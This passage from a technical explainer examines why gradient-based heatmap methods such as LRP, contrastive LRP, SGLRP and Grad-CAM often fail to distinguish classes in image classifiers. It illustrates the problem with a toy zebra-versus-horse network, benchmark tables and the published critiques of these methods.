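Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for sequences of different non-negative matrices. They track the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns of the product. This cosine never decreases and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. Its limit must be 1, because a cosine that stayed below a smaller limit would have to keep growing by some minimum factor and would eventually pass that limit. The proof requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Under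 these conditions, the product approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. The heatmap then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and the class can change only its overall size or sign. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes differences in size as well.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so its practical importance depends on how fast the columns converge. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns pointed in the same direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly across the whole image. Neurons at distant locations draw on different pixels, so their columns start at right angles and converge separately at each location until the filters overlap enough to connect the locations.

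### Three tests and one exception

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. They used 200 validation images and three tests.

The random-logit test compares the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen one. Similarity is measured with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The layer-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole map, so Sixt and colleagues repeated the comparison with one map inverted and reported the higher similarity.

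The third test, cosine similarity convergence, is their own. It keeps the weights unchanged, starts with two random relevance vectors at an upper layer, propagates both downwards with the method under test, and measures the cosine similarity between them at each layer. If the method converges to a rank-1 matrix, the cosine approaches 1. They traced 1,000 paths, using five random vectors per image.

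In the random-logit test, SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Layer randomisation separated the methods into the same two groups. The table also lists each method's results from the analysis and the convergence test.

| Method | What it passes back | Does it converge? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, alpha 1, beta 0 | Shares of positive contributions only | Yes, among the fastest; cosine above 0.999999 even in the small network |
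| Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | The same shares after layers with non-negative outputs | Yes |
| LRP, alpha 2, beta 1 | Positive and negative shares in fixed proportion | Yes |
| LRP, alpha 5, beta 4 | The same, with more weight on negatives | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet | Estimated signal directions in place of weights | Yes, among the fastest |
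| PatternAttribution | Weights multiplied by those directions | Yes, more slowly |
| Guided backpropagation, Deconv, RectGrad | Gradients with negative or low values set to zero | Yes, though the theorem does not cover them |
| LRP, basic rule | Gradient times input, in networks of this type | No |
| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative contributions that can turn into each other | No |

DeepLIFT, which measures contributions from a baseline input, was the only modified backpropagation method in the study to pass. (Sixt and colleagues count the basic LRP rule as a gradient method.) DeepLIFT keeps separate channels for positive and negative relevance, and at each linear layer both channels feed both. For a neuron whose value lies above its baseline, the positive channel is

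$$r^{+}_{\text{below}} = (W^{+})^{T} r^{+}_{\text{above}} + (W^{-})^{T} r^{-}_{\text{above}}$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights. A negative weight therefore turns negative relevance into positive relevance. In the two-layer zebra example, the basic rule gave the front half 0.5 for zebra because it suppresses the plain-hide feature. The same connection gives it −1 for horse, while the alpha 1, beta 0 rule gives it zero for both classes.

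To check that the mixing was responsible, Sixt and colleagues removed it by letting positive relevance pass only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. This leaves two separate chains, and both converge, since multiplying two matrices with no positive entries gives a matrix with no negative entries. The altered DeepLIFT converged as fast as the alpha 1, beta 0 rule. This is good evidence for their account, because the ablation changes only one step of the method.

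Negative entries make it possible for classes to stay apart, but don't guarantee it. For example, a matrix with columns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) is a rotation, and its columns stay at right angles however often it is multiplied by itself. With alpha 2 and beta 1, the negative part is apparently too weak to have much effect. Simulated chains still converged when the weight on negative entries was below about 4, which led Sixt and colleagues to try alpha 5 and beta 4. On VGG-16, this setting reduced convergence but made the heatmaps noisier. A neuron with one unit of relevance then passes down 5 units of positive relevance and 4 of negative, so the absolute amount can grow ninefold per layer while the total stays at 1. The noise probably comes from these large opposing amounts, which have to cancel almost exactly.

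Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why few users had noticed the problem. Nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like, so users can easily blame the network for a strange one. Standard image collections also tend to label one object per photograph, and a heatmap that marks this object looks right. Sixt and colleagues say the fault may do little harm in the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues, because local low-level features predict the disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence. That may be true for finding damaged tissue, but the study was meant to show the evidence for Alzheimer's in particular. If its network behaved like VGG-16, a heatmap for "healthy" would have marked nearly the same tissue, which would be easy to check by computing one.

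Other networks show the same behaviour. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared heatmaps for competing labels on the same image and found that, across several convolutional architectures and datasets, many widely used methods produced nearly identical heatmaps.

### Three accounts of the cause

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already reported that LRP maps for different classes were almost identical on three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they explained the top three predictions and a group of ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The map for the random group looked like the others.

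Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity to the network's ReLU and max-pooling layers. For a given image, the ReLU function switches some neurons off by replacing negative sums with zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region. They argue that relevance can reach only the neurons that were active and had the largest value in their region, and that these are the same neurons for every class. The maps therefore have the same non-zero pattern, with values that differ only slightly. Gu and colleagues also apply this explanation to guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

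Sixt and colleagues disagree with Gu and colleagues, who blame the ReLU masks and pooling switches. The gradient passes through the same masks and switches but does not converge, so Sixt and colleagues argue that these cannot be sufficient. They describe Gu and colleagues' claim as being about "missing" masks and switches, although it is about the ones that are present. The toy classifier supports the logic of their argument. All three features are active for both zebra and horse, but the contributions are (4, 3, −1) and (4, −1, 2). A shared set of active neurons limits where relevance can go but does not determine how much each neuron gets, or with which sign.

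Whether the gradient distinguishes classes depends on the measure. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compares how a method ranks the pixels for a network's top two classes. On 50 photographs and VGG-16, every LRP rule tested except the basic one ranked them almost the same way for both classes. This agrees with Sixt and colleagues, since the basic rule is the gradient times the input. But in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) looked at basic-rule maps for a cat and a dog in one photograph and judged that they marked the same areas for both. Both findings can hold if the gradient maps fall on the same objects but differ in fine, noisy detail. A pixel-by-pixel measure would then show a difference of little use to someone looking at the heatmap.

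*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives a third account, meant to also cover guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which do not multiply non-negative matrices. They argue that these methods share a "negative filtering rule" with the alpha 1, beta 0 rule, which deletes negative terms during the backward pass. The resulting map resembles the input image.

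For example, let the input be (1, 0), and let two hidden neurons have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both are active, because a ReLU neuron without a bias is active exactly when its weights point partly along the input. If a class adds the two neurons, its gradient is (2, 0), which points along the input. If another class subtracts the second neuron from the first, its gradient is (0, 2), at right angles to the input. Deleting the negative term changes it to (1, 1), which points partly along the input and so partly along the first class's gradient. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a one-hidden-layer network with enough random neurons, whose weights favour no direction, the filtered result is approximately the input itself. They also show that alignment at one layer improves alignment at the next, under conditions that trained networks meet only partly. In a trained VGG-16, the maps lose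 the background and keep the edges of the object.

On this account, as on that of Sixt and colleagues, the plain gradient is different, but the two accounts lead to different predictions about changes to the upper layers. According to Zheng and colleagues, a theory based on rank-1 convergence implies that no change there matters. They set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, for instance keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer, and much of the content of the heatmaps disappeared. Some changes to the upper layers therefore do affect the maps. The result is a weaker objection to the theorem, because the theorem excludes columns of zeros and columns at right angles, and deleting most weights can easily produce both. Neither theory covers alpha 2, beta 1, which retains negative relevance but still converges.

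Sixt and colleagues regard class-insensitivity as a failure to explain the prediction. Zheng and colleagues instead say the maps show which input information the network used, and should not be read as scores of how much each pixel mattered. On that reading, a heatmap might correctly show that the network used the animal's outline and stripes without showing which of them favoured zebra.

### Composite rules: different regions, the same details

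Defenders of LRP accept part of the criticism. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that the alpha-beta rule doesn't discriminate between classes when applied to every layer. They recommend a composite of rules that keeps alpha-beta for the convolutional layers. In the photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, maps made with a single rule for every layer marked the same areas whichever animal was the target, while the composite maps changed with the target.

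They then measured what share of the positive relevance fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the target object. The Pascal VOC photographs often contain objects of several classes, while the annotated ImageNet photographs have one class each.

| Photographs and network | Alpha 1, beta 0 throughout | Composite with alpha 1 | Relevance spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | 0.403 | 0.539 | 0.322 |
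| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.547 |

The composite did much better than the uniform rule where a photograph could contain several classes, but no better overall where it contained one. This would be expected if the uniform rule finds objects regardless of class, though the networks differ too. On ImageNet, the composite still did better on small objects, with 0.347 against 0.306 when the box covered at most a quarter of the image.

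Sixt and colleagues tested two composites and found that they postponed the problem. On VGG-16, relevance did not converge in the fully connected layers, but it began to converge as soon as the alpha-beta rule took over. Changing the class could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but it could not bring out different details within a region. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few filters are enough to connect the whole image. On this network, the composite did not prevent convergence across the image. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) write that the composite's maps do change with the class, but describe them as a fixed map whose parts the upper layers can rescale on a coarse grid.

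For the quagga-like animal, a coarse grid might be enough. The composite that gave the front and rear halves (5, 1) for zebra gives them (1, 4) for horse, because the stripes and the plain hide are in different places. A coarse grid would be much less useful for two classes that differ in texture and outline at the same spot, such as two similar dog breeds.

Theory gives little help in choosing a rule. Supporters of LRP have often cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust the method. It derives the rules by approximating each layer around a chosen reference point. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if these points stay fixed for small changes in a layer's input, the result takes a form similar to gradient times input. If the points may vary with the input, a suitable choice can justify any heatmap. They also rechecked a claim by Arras and colleagues that the method is not class-insensitive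 on CLEVR-XAI, a collection of images with questions about them. The alpha 1, beta 0 maps did not visibly change for a wrong answer or even for a different question.

### What randomisation tests can establish

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the tests themselves in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly in tests that randomise the upper layers, yet clearly beat gradient methods in occlusion tests, which check faithfulness, in this case by blurring the most relevant patches first.

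One reason is that a noisy method can score better than a clean one without being more faithful to the network. The similarity measure, SSIM, contains a factor that depends on the covariance between two maps, so two maps of unrelated random noise score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result.

Randomisation also changes the network less than one might expect. ResNets have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the thousand classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too. Pixels that the lower layers do not respond to should also stay irrelevant when the layers above are randomised. Strongly active neurons tend to keep contributing strongly under random weights. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as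 active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive sum is at most about 3%.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the importance of this last effect. They propagated relevance from only the strongest 10% or only the weakest 10% of the active neurons in a layer of VGG-16. The two choices gave practically the same heatmap in the upper layers, so large activations can't be the whole explanation.

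Binder and colleagues still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the heatmap, but they reject using its scores to rank the methods that pass. Occlusion tests can't provide that ranking here either. They mostly check whether a heatmap finds the pixels that matter to one class score, so a map that marks the animal for every target class could do very well.

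The criticism limits what SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8 can show, because noise may account for some of the difference between those maps. It is a much weaker explanation for values close to 1 in the random-logit test, where only the target class changes. Heatmaps for zebra and horse can legitimately overlap there, because the two classes share evidence from body shape, but faithful heatmaps would have to differ on the stripes. The cosine test avoids both objections because it uses neither SSIM nor randomised weights.

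## Contrastive relevance propagation: zebra against everything else

Gu and colleagues ran VGG-16 on photographs that contained both zebras and elephants, and used LRP to explain "zebra" and "African elephant" separately. They used the positive-only rule (alpha 1, beta 0) above the first layer. Both heatmaps marked both animals, as expected, because this rule's maps barely depend on the class.

Their remedy is contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP). They observed that prominent edges get high relevance whatever the class, while the pixels specific to a class get more relevance for that class than for others. So they compute a second map for "not zebra", subtract it from the zebra map and set negative results to zero:

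$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

On the same photographs, the contrastive maps marked only the animal named by the target class, even when a herd of each was present.

### Two versions of "not zebra"

The network has no output for "not zebra", so Gu and colleagues build one in two ways. CLRP1 divides the zebra logit equally among all the other classes and runs LRP from those. CLRP2 keeps the zebra output but reverses the sign of its last-layer weights, so whatever lowered the zebra score now raises the "not zebra" score. In both versions, the "not zebra" map starts from the same total as the zebra map.

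In the toy classifier, CLRP1 gives horse and elephant 3 units each. Under the positive-only rule, each class passes two-thirds of its share to body shape and one-third to plain hide.

| Map | Body shape | Stripes | Plain hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, ordinary LRP | 3.43 | 2.57 | 0 |
| CLRP1: dual map | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| CLRP1: difference | −0.57 | 2.57 | −2 |
| CLRP1: after clipping | 0 | 2.57 | 0 |
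| CLRP2: dual map | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CLRP2: difference | 3.43 | 2.57 | −6 |
| CLRP2: after clipping | 3.43 | 2.57 | 0 |

CLRP1 keeps only the stripes, which seems sensible because body shape does not help separate zebra from horse. But the −0.57 for body shape is hard to defend, since body shape adds as much to the zebra logit as to the horse logit, and more than to the elephant logit. The score is negative because CLRP1 distributes 6 units of relevance for the other classes, the same total as for zebra, although their logits average only 4. Apart from relevance absorbed by biases, the equal totals also make every CLRP map sum to zero before clipping, whereas zebra's actual lead over the average of the other two classes is 2.

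With the weights negated, the contributions to "not zebra" are −4, −3 and 1. The positive-only rule therefore assigns the whole dual score to plain hide. The zebra map is already zero there, so CLRP2 changes nothing after clipping.

In a deeper network, subtracting the dual map can make a difference, because clipping happens only at the pixels and one pixel can feed features both for and against zebra. In the version of the example where the front and rear halves of the animal feed the three features, ordinary LRP with the positive-only rule gives the halves 4.29 and 1.71. The dual map sends its 6 units through plain hide to the rear half. Subtracting it leaves 4.29 and −4.29, or 4.29 and 0 after clipping, so the rear half no longer looks like evidence for zebra. In effect, the dual map restores the negative contributions that the positive-only rule discarded at the last layer.

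But it doesn't bring them back at their original strength. If plain hide had lowered the zebra logit by 0.01 instead of 1, it would still have received the entire dual score, and the rear half would still have vanished. This is probably less extreme in real networks, where many features share the dual score. CLRP2 also needs a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently. Under the basic rule, reversing all the weights leaves each feature's share unchanged, so the dual map equals the zebra map and the difference is blank.

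### Excitation backpropagation and the pointing game

The idea of negated weights comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). Excitation backpropagation treats relevance as the probability that a random walk visits a neuron. The walk starts at the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time. The probability of moving to a neuron is proportional to its activation times the connecting weight, or zero if that weight is negative. These probabilities equal the shares in positive-only LRP.

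Zhang and colleagues had also noticed that their map for "elephant" failed to suppress a zebra in the same photograph. Their contrastive version gives each class a dual unit with negated weights, subtracts the two sets of probabilities just below the output, and sends the difference down through the network in one pass. The subtraction cancels the probability that both sets assign to the same neurons, and the method sets any remaining negative values to zero.

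They devised the pointing game to measure whether a map finds the right object. The experimenter names a class that is present in the image, and the method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. An image is "difficult" if objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of it and at least one other class is present. The table gives the percentage of hits, averaged over classes, for GoogLeNet on two collections of photographs, Pascal VOC (4,952 images) and COCO (40,137).

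| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Contrast adds about 6 points on all VOC images and about 12 on the difficult ones. This is good evidence that the subtraction helps separate classes, because a map that marks every object would often point at the wrong one in a difficult image.

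The gain depends on how the two maps are normalised. When Zhang and colleagues removed the step that makes the probabilities at each neuron sum to one, accuracy on the difficult VOC images was 41.6%. Normalising only the finished maps gave 58.1%, still below the figure without any contrast. They also added the dual unit to Deconv, which discards negative signals in the backward pass, and its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. With plain gradients, the dual unit produced a blank map, because negating the last-layer weights reverses every gradient without changing its size.

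Contrast gave much worse results when the task was to locate the main object in ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the object by thresholding the map, and counted the box as wrong if it overlapped too little with the annotated one. The error rate was 38.7% without contrast and 57.0% with it. They explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. A map of a zebra's stripes may explain quite well why the prediction is zebra rather than something else, but it outlines the animal poorly.

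### What the ImageNet tests measured

Gu and colleagues tested CLRP on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Pointing at the centre of the image does surprisingly well there, so they made the pointing game harder by keeping only the strongest pixels, up to a chosen share of the map's total, and counting a hit if these pixels lay inside the box around the target object. Both versions of CLRP scored clearly higher than LRP at every share tested, on AlexNet and on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did better than CLRP on VGG-16 when only the very strongest pixels were kept.

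They take the improvement over LRP as a sign that the subtraction removes relevance from cluttered backgrounds and from other objects. The test can't separate these two effects, because most ImageNet photographs have a single labelled class. A method can therefore score well by removing the background without distinguishing zebras from other objects.

In their second test, they covered the highest point of each map with a 9 by 9 patch of average colour and recorded how far the activation of the correct class fell.

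| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| CLRP1 | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

CLRP1 improves on LRP by 29% on AlexNet but by only about 4% on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation has by far the largest drop. Gu and colleagues treat a larger drop as a sign of a more discriminative map, but the guided backpropagation result doesn't fit that interpretation well. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, find that guided backpropagation maps are easier for people to interpret than plain gradient maps but less sensitive to the class.

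The toy classifier shows the problem with measuring only the drop in one class's activation. Removing body shape lowers the zebra logit by 4 and removing stripes lowers it by 3, so the ordinary LRP map, whose highest value is on body shape, scores better on the test than the CLRP1 map. Yet removing body shape leaves zebra's lead over horse at 1, while removing stripes puts horse ahead by 3. The drop shows that a patch mattered to that class, but one has to measure the other classes as well to learn whether it mattered to the choice between classes.

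This objection applies if the activation is a logit, and Gu and colleagues do use "activation value" to mean the score before the softmax. A drop in probability would partly reflect the scores of the other classes. Removing body shape lowers the zebra probability from 0.705 to 0.576, whereas removing stripes lowers it to 0.045.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a test of contrast. For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a toyshop, they explained eight active neurons in a fully connected layer. Ordinary LRP gave almost the same map for all eight, while CLRP2 connected individual neurons with different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. They then covered the patch that CLRP2 had picked for each neuron and measured all eight activations. The largest drop was often in the neuron for which CLRP2 had chosen the patch. Gu and colleagues say that other neurons and patch sizes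 gave similar results, but the detailed results come from one photograph. (They did not use CLRP1 here, because the other neurons in a layer do not together represent the opposite of one neuron.)

### What subtraction and clipping leave out

Clipping removes all the evidence against zebra. In the toy classifier, CLRP1 gives plain hide −2 before clipping, which is the most useful value in the map for someone who suspects the animal is a horse. After clipping, plain hide gets zero, the same as a feature with no effect on any class. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes competitive LRP, an alternative that keeps some negative evidence. It computes an LRP map for every class and keeps a pixel's relevance for the target only if it is positive and no other class gives that pixel more, or negative and no other class gives it less. With the basic rule, zebra keeps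 all its values, (4, 3, −1), including the 4 for body shape that it shares with horse. Elephant keeps nothing, because horse has at least as much relevance for every feature that favours elephant.

Subtraction also doesn't remove the cause of the maps' similarity. Sixt and colleagues note that contrastive excitation backpropagation increases class sensitivity by changing the rule for the final fully connected layer. Below that layer, relevance still passes through the same non-negative shares, which make patterns more alike with each layer. Suppose the two halves of the animal again have four more layers beneath them, each mixing relevance as in the earlier example. The zebra map becomes (3.64, 2.36) and the CLRP1 dual map (3.50, 2.50). Their difference leaves 0.14 on one pixel, about 2% of the score. Rescaling for display shows that pixel at full colour intensity, so a contrastive map can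 look decisive even when the two maps behind it were nearly identical.

This matters less when the zebras and elephants stand apart, since relevance at distant places in the image mixes slowly. It probably also explains why CLRP1 can remove the elephants even though the elephant class receives only 1/999 of the dual score. The LRP map for almost any class marks both animals, so the average over the other 999 classes does too.

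Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CLRP still gives similar explanations for similar classes. Features that all dogs share should survive in the map for any one breed, because most of the other 999 classes are not dogs. In an extreme case from the toy classifier, CLRP1 gives (0.24, 0, 0.83) for horse and (0.14, 0, 0.50) for elephant, which are the same map after rescaling. Stripes lower the horse logit and do not affect the elephant logit, but the positive-only rule discarded that difference. Gu and colleagues also found that the maps for some classes were distinct but not meaningful. They suggest possible reasons, including incomplete learning, biased training data and the fact that VGG-16 was not trained to assign several labels to one image.

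### Weighting the other classes by their probability

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to the equal weights in CLRP1. With about 60 kinds of bird among the ImageNet classes, a map for one bird has many close rivals, and CLRP1 penalises them no more than it penalises a submarine. Their method, SGLRP, starts from the gradient of the target's probability with respect to every logit:

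$$R_t = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad R_n = -\,p_t\, p_n \quad \text{for every other class } n$$

The starting values still add up to zero, but each rival's share of the penalty is now proportional to its probability. If the network gives zebra a probability of 0.5 and elephant 0.4, elephant receives 80% of the penalty. SGLRP then uses the same propagation rules and clipping as CLRP.

In the toy classifier, horse takes 88% of the penalty and elephant 12%. The finished map is still proportional to the CLRP1 map, because the positive-only rule divides relevance identically for horse and elephant, and better weights can't recover the difference between the two classes that the rule discards.

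Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG-16, measuring changes in the target class's probability. When the target was the correct class, covering the patch chosen by SGLRP lowered its probability more than covering the patch chosen by LRP or CLRP, at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse class map with guided backpropagation, did slightly better than SGLRP from 5 pixels upwards. They recognised that a method might do well on this test just by finding the most prominent object, so they ran it again with the second most probable class as the target. SGLRP now produced the largest drop at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind CLRP. Covering the patch chosen by LRP raised the target's probability, which suggests that LRP had highlighted the object of the most probable class.

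This is much better evidence of contrast than a drop for the correct class, because finding the dominant object now counts against a method. It still compares one class with all the others together, so the probability lost by the target could go to any of them. SGLRP also failed visibly when the target filled the whole image. When the target was a minor part of the scene, as with some chocolate sauce, the subtraction for other classes overwhelmed it.

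Wang and Wang call using the softmax gradient as the starting relevance "insufficiently justified". LRP was designed to divide up a score, but a gradient is a rate of change. At a zebra probability of 0.5 the starting relevance is 0.25, and at 0.999 it is about 0.001, so a more confident prediction has less relevance to distribute. Rescaling the map hides this drop but doesn't correct the balance between classes. For each feature to get its value times its effect on the probability, the starting relevance for a class has to be the gradient multiplied by that class's logit. With that change and the basic rule, body shape gets +0.05 in the toy classifier. SGLRP gives it −0.02, although body shape helps zebra against elephant and makes no difference against horse.

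## Grad-CAM: three questions about one photograph

LRP heatmaps can become less specific to the class as relevance passes down through many layers. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) avoids this long descent by stopping at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) chose that layer because its features are specific enough to separate classes but still have a location in the image. The resulting map is coarse. In VGG-16 it has only 14 by 14 cells, so the software has to enlarge it to cover the photograph.

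### From channels to a heatmap

A convolutional layer produces many channels. Each channel is a grid of activations that records how strongly one pattern is present at each place. The user picks a target class $c$, and Grad-CAM computes the gradient of that class's logit with respect to every cell of every channel $A^k$. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of a channel to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative results to zero:

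$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the last convolutional layer has a 2 by 2 grid and two channels. The stripes channel is 4 at top left, where a zebra stands, and the trunk channel is 4 at bottom right, where an elephant stands. All other cells are zero. The network averages each channel, which gives 1 for both, and then applies zebra weights of 3 for stripes and −2 for trunk, so the zebra logit is 1. Each cell has a weight of 1/4 in its channel's average, so the gradient is 0.75 in every stripes cell and −0.5 in every trunk cell. Multiplying the gradients by the activations gives 3 at top left and −2 at bottom right. The final step sets the −2 to zero, which leaves only the zebra's cell in the map.

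That final step makes Grad-CAM much better at locating objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions of ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 59.65% with the step and 74.98% without it. They suggest that negative values tend to mark other objects in the photograph. But the step also discards the information that the trunk lowered the zebra score.

The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and comparing the changes in the class score with the heatmap. Grad-CAM had the highest rank correlation, though still a weak one, at 0.254, compared with 0.220 for contrastive excitation backpropagation and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

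### Maps for a class the network rejects

Grad-CAM produces a map for any class the user names. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about images what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap. When a classifier is wrong, comparing the maps for the correct and the predicted class can show which object or detail led to the mistake.

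A Grad-CAM map for a rejected class does not show how close the network came to choosing it. For a test photograph of a dog and a cat, VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1. An imperceptible change to the image then raised the probability of "airliner" to more than 0.9999 and lowered that of "boxer" to about $10^{-20}$. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat, respectively.

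Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also shows that the map for a class doesn't reveal how much probability the network assigns to that class. A probability of $10^{-20}$ puts the boxer logit about 46 below the airliner logit, yet the boxer map looks normal because it only locates features that raise the boxer logit and the software rescales it for display.

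How large a map's values are before rescaling carries some information. In a variant of the pointing game, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for a network's top five predictions and let each method reject a class if the highest value in the map for that class fell below a threshold. Rejecting a class absent from the photograph counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive excitation backpropagation scored 60.30%.

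### What averaging distorts

In the example above, the map accounted exactly for the zebra logit, to which the two cells contributed 3 and −2, because the network itself averages each channel. Many networks instead give each cell its own weight, and then Grad-CAM's averaging can make the map misleading.

Suppose the stripes channel has the value 2 at top left and bottom right, and the zebra logit weights those cells by 3 and −1 and ignores the others, so they contribute 6 and −2. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients (3, 0, 0 and −1) to 0.5 and multiplies the channel by that average, which gives 1 in both cells. The map therefore shows the bottom-right cell as evidence for zebra, as strong as the top-left cell, even though it lowers the zebra score.

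Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then sums over channels:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, this gives the correct 6 and −2. Draelos and Carin prove that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the cells of the HiResCAM map add up to the logit, apart from the bias. If the network averages each channel first, as standard ResNets do, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, neither method has a guarantee. The guarantee covers only cells of the last convolutional layer, and each cell usually depends on a larger patch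 of the photograph than the square the software draws over it.

Draelos and Carin measured the distortion by modifying two networks so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would differ, then computing the distance between each map and the true contributions. The distance was always zero for HiResCAM, which follows from the proof, and averaged between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the object class and the network.

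In their study, 42 crowd workers looked at 250 pairs of maps and judged which highlighted region was bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For most classes, they chose Grad-CAM more often on all three counts. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects. The less accurate method produced the maps that looked better, which is a good reason not to treat a neat highlight on the right object as evidence that an explanation is correct. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct, because the network may have used the background.

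### Three questions about a bullmastiff

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, reused the dog-and-cat photograph from the Grad-CAM paper, where Selvaraju and colleagues had called the dog a boxer. The VGG-16 in the newer study predicted "bullmastiff", so boxer was a natural foil. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, asked three questions about this photograph. They answered all three with Grad-CAM, changing only the quantity whose gradient they backpropagated.

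The third question uses a loss, the penalty the network would receive in training if the correct answer were boxer. The last column of the table shows the same three calculations for the 2 by 2 example, with horse as the foil. The horse weights are −1 for stripes and −2 for trunk, so the horse logit is −3.

| Question | Gradient sent back | What the map marks | Zebra example before clipping (top left, bottom right) |
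|---|---|---|---|
| Why bullmastiff? | Bullmastiff logit | The dog's face | 3, −2 |
| What if there were no bullmastiff? | Bullmastiff logit, sign reversed | The cat | −3, 2 |
| Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer? | Loss for predicting boxer | The dog's jowls and the cat | 3.93, 0 |

The trunk disappears from the third answer because it counts equally against zebra and horse.

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the second map as a "counterfactual explanation". "Counterfactual" usually refers to a changed input that the model would classify differently, but here nobody changes the photograph or runs the network again. Before clipping, the second map is the first with its signs reversed, so it shows the regions that lower the bullmastiff score. A more accurate question would be "what in this photograph counts against bullmastiff?"

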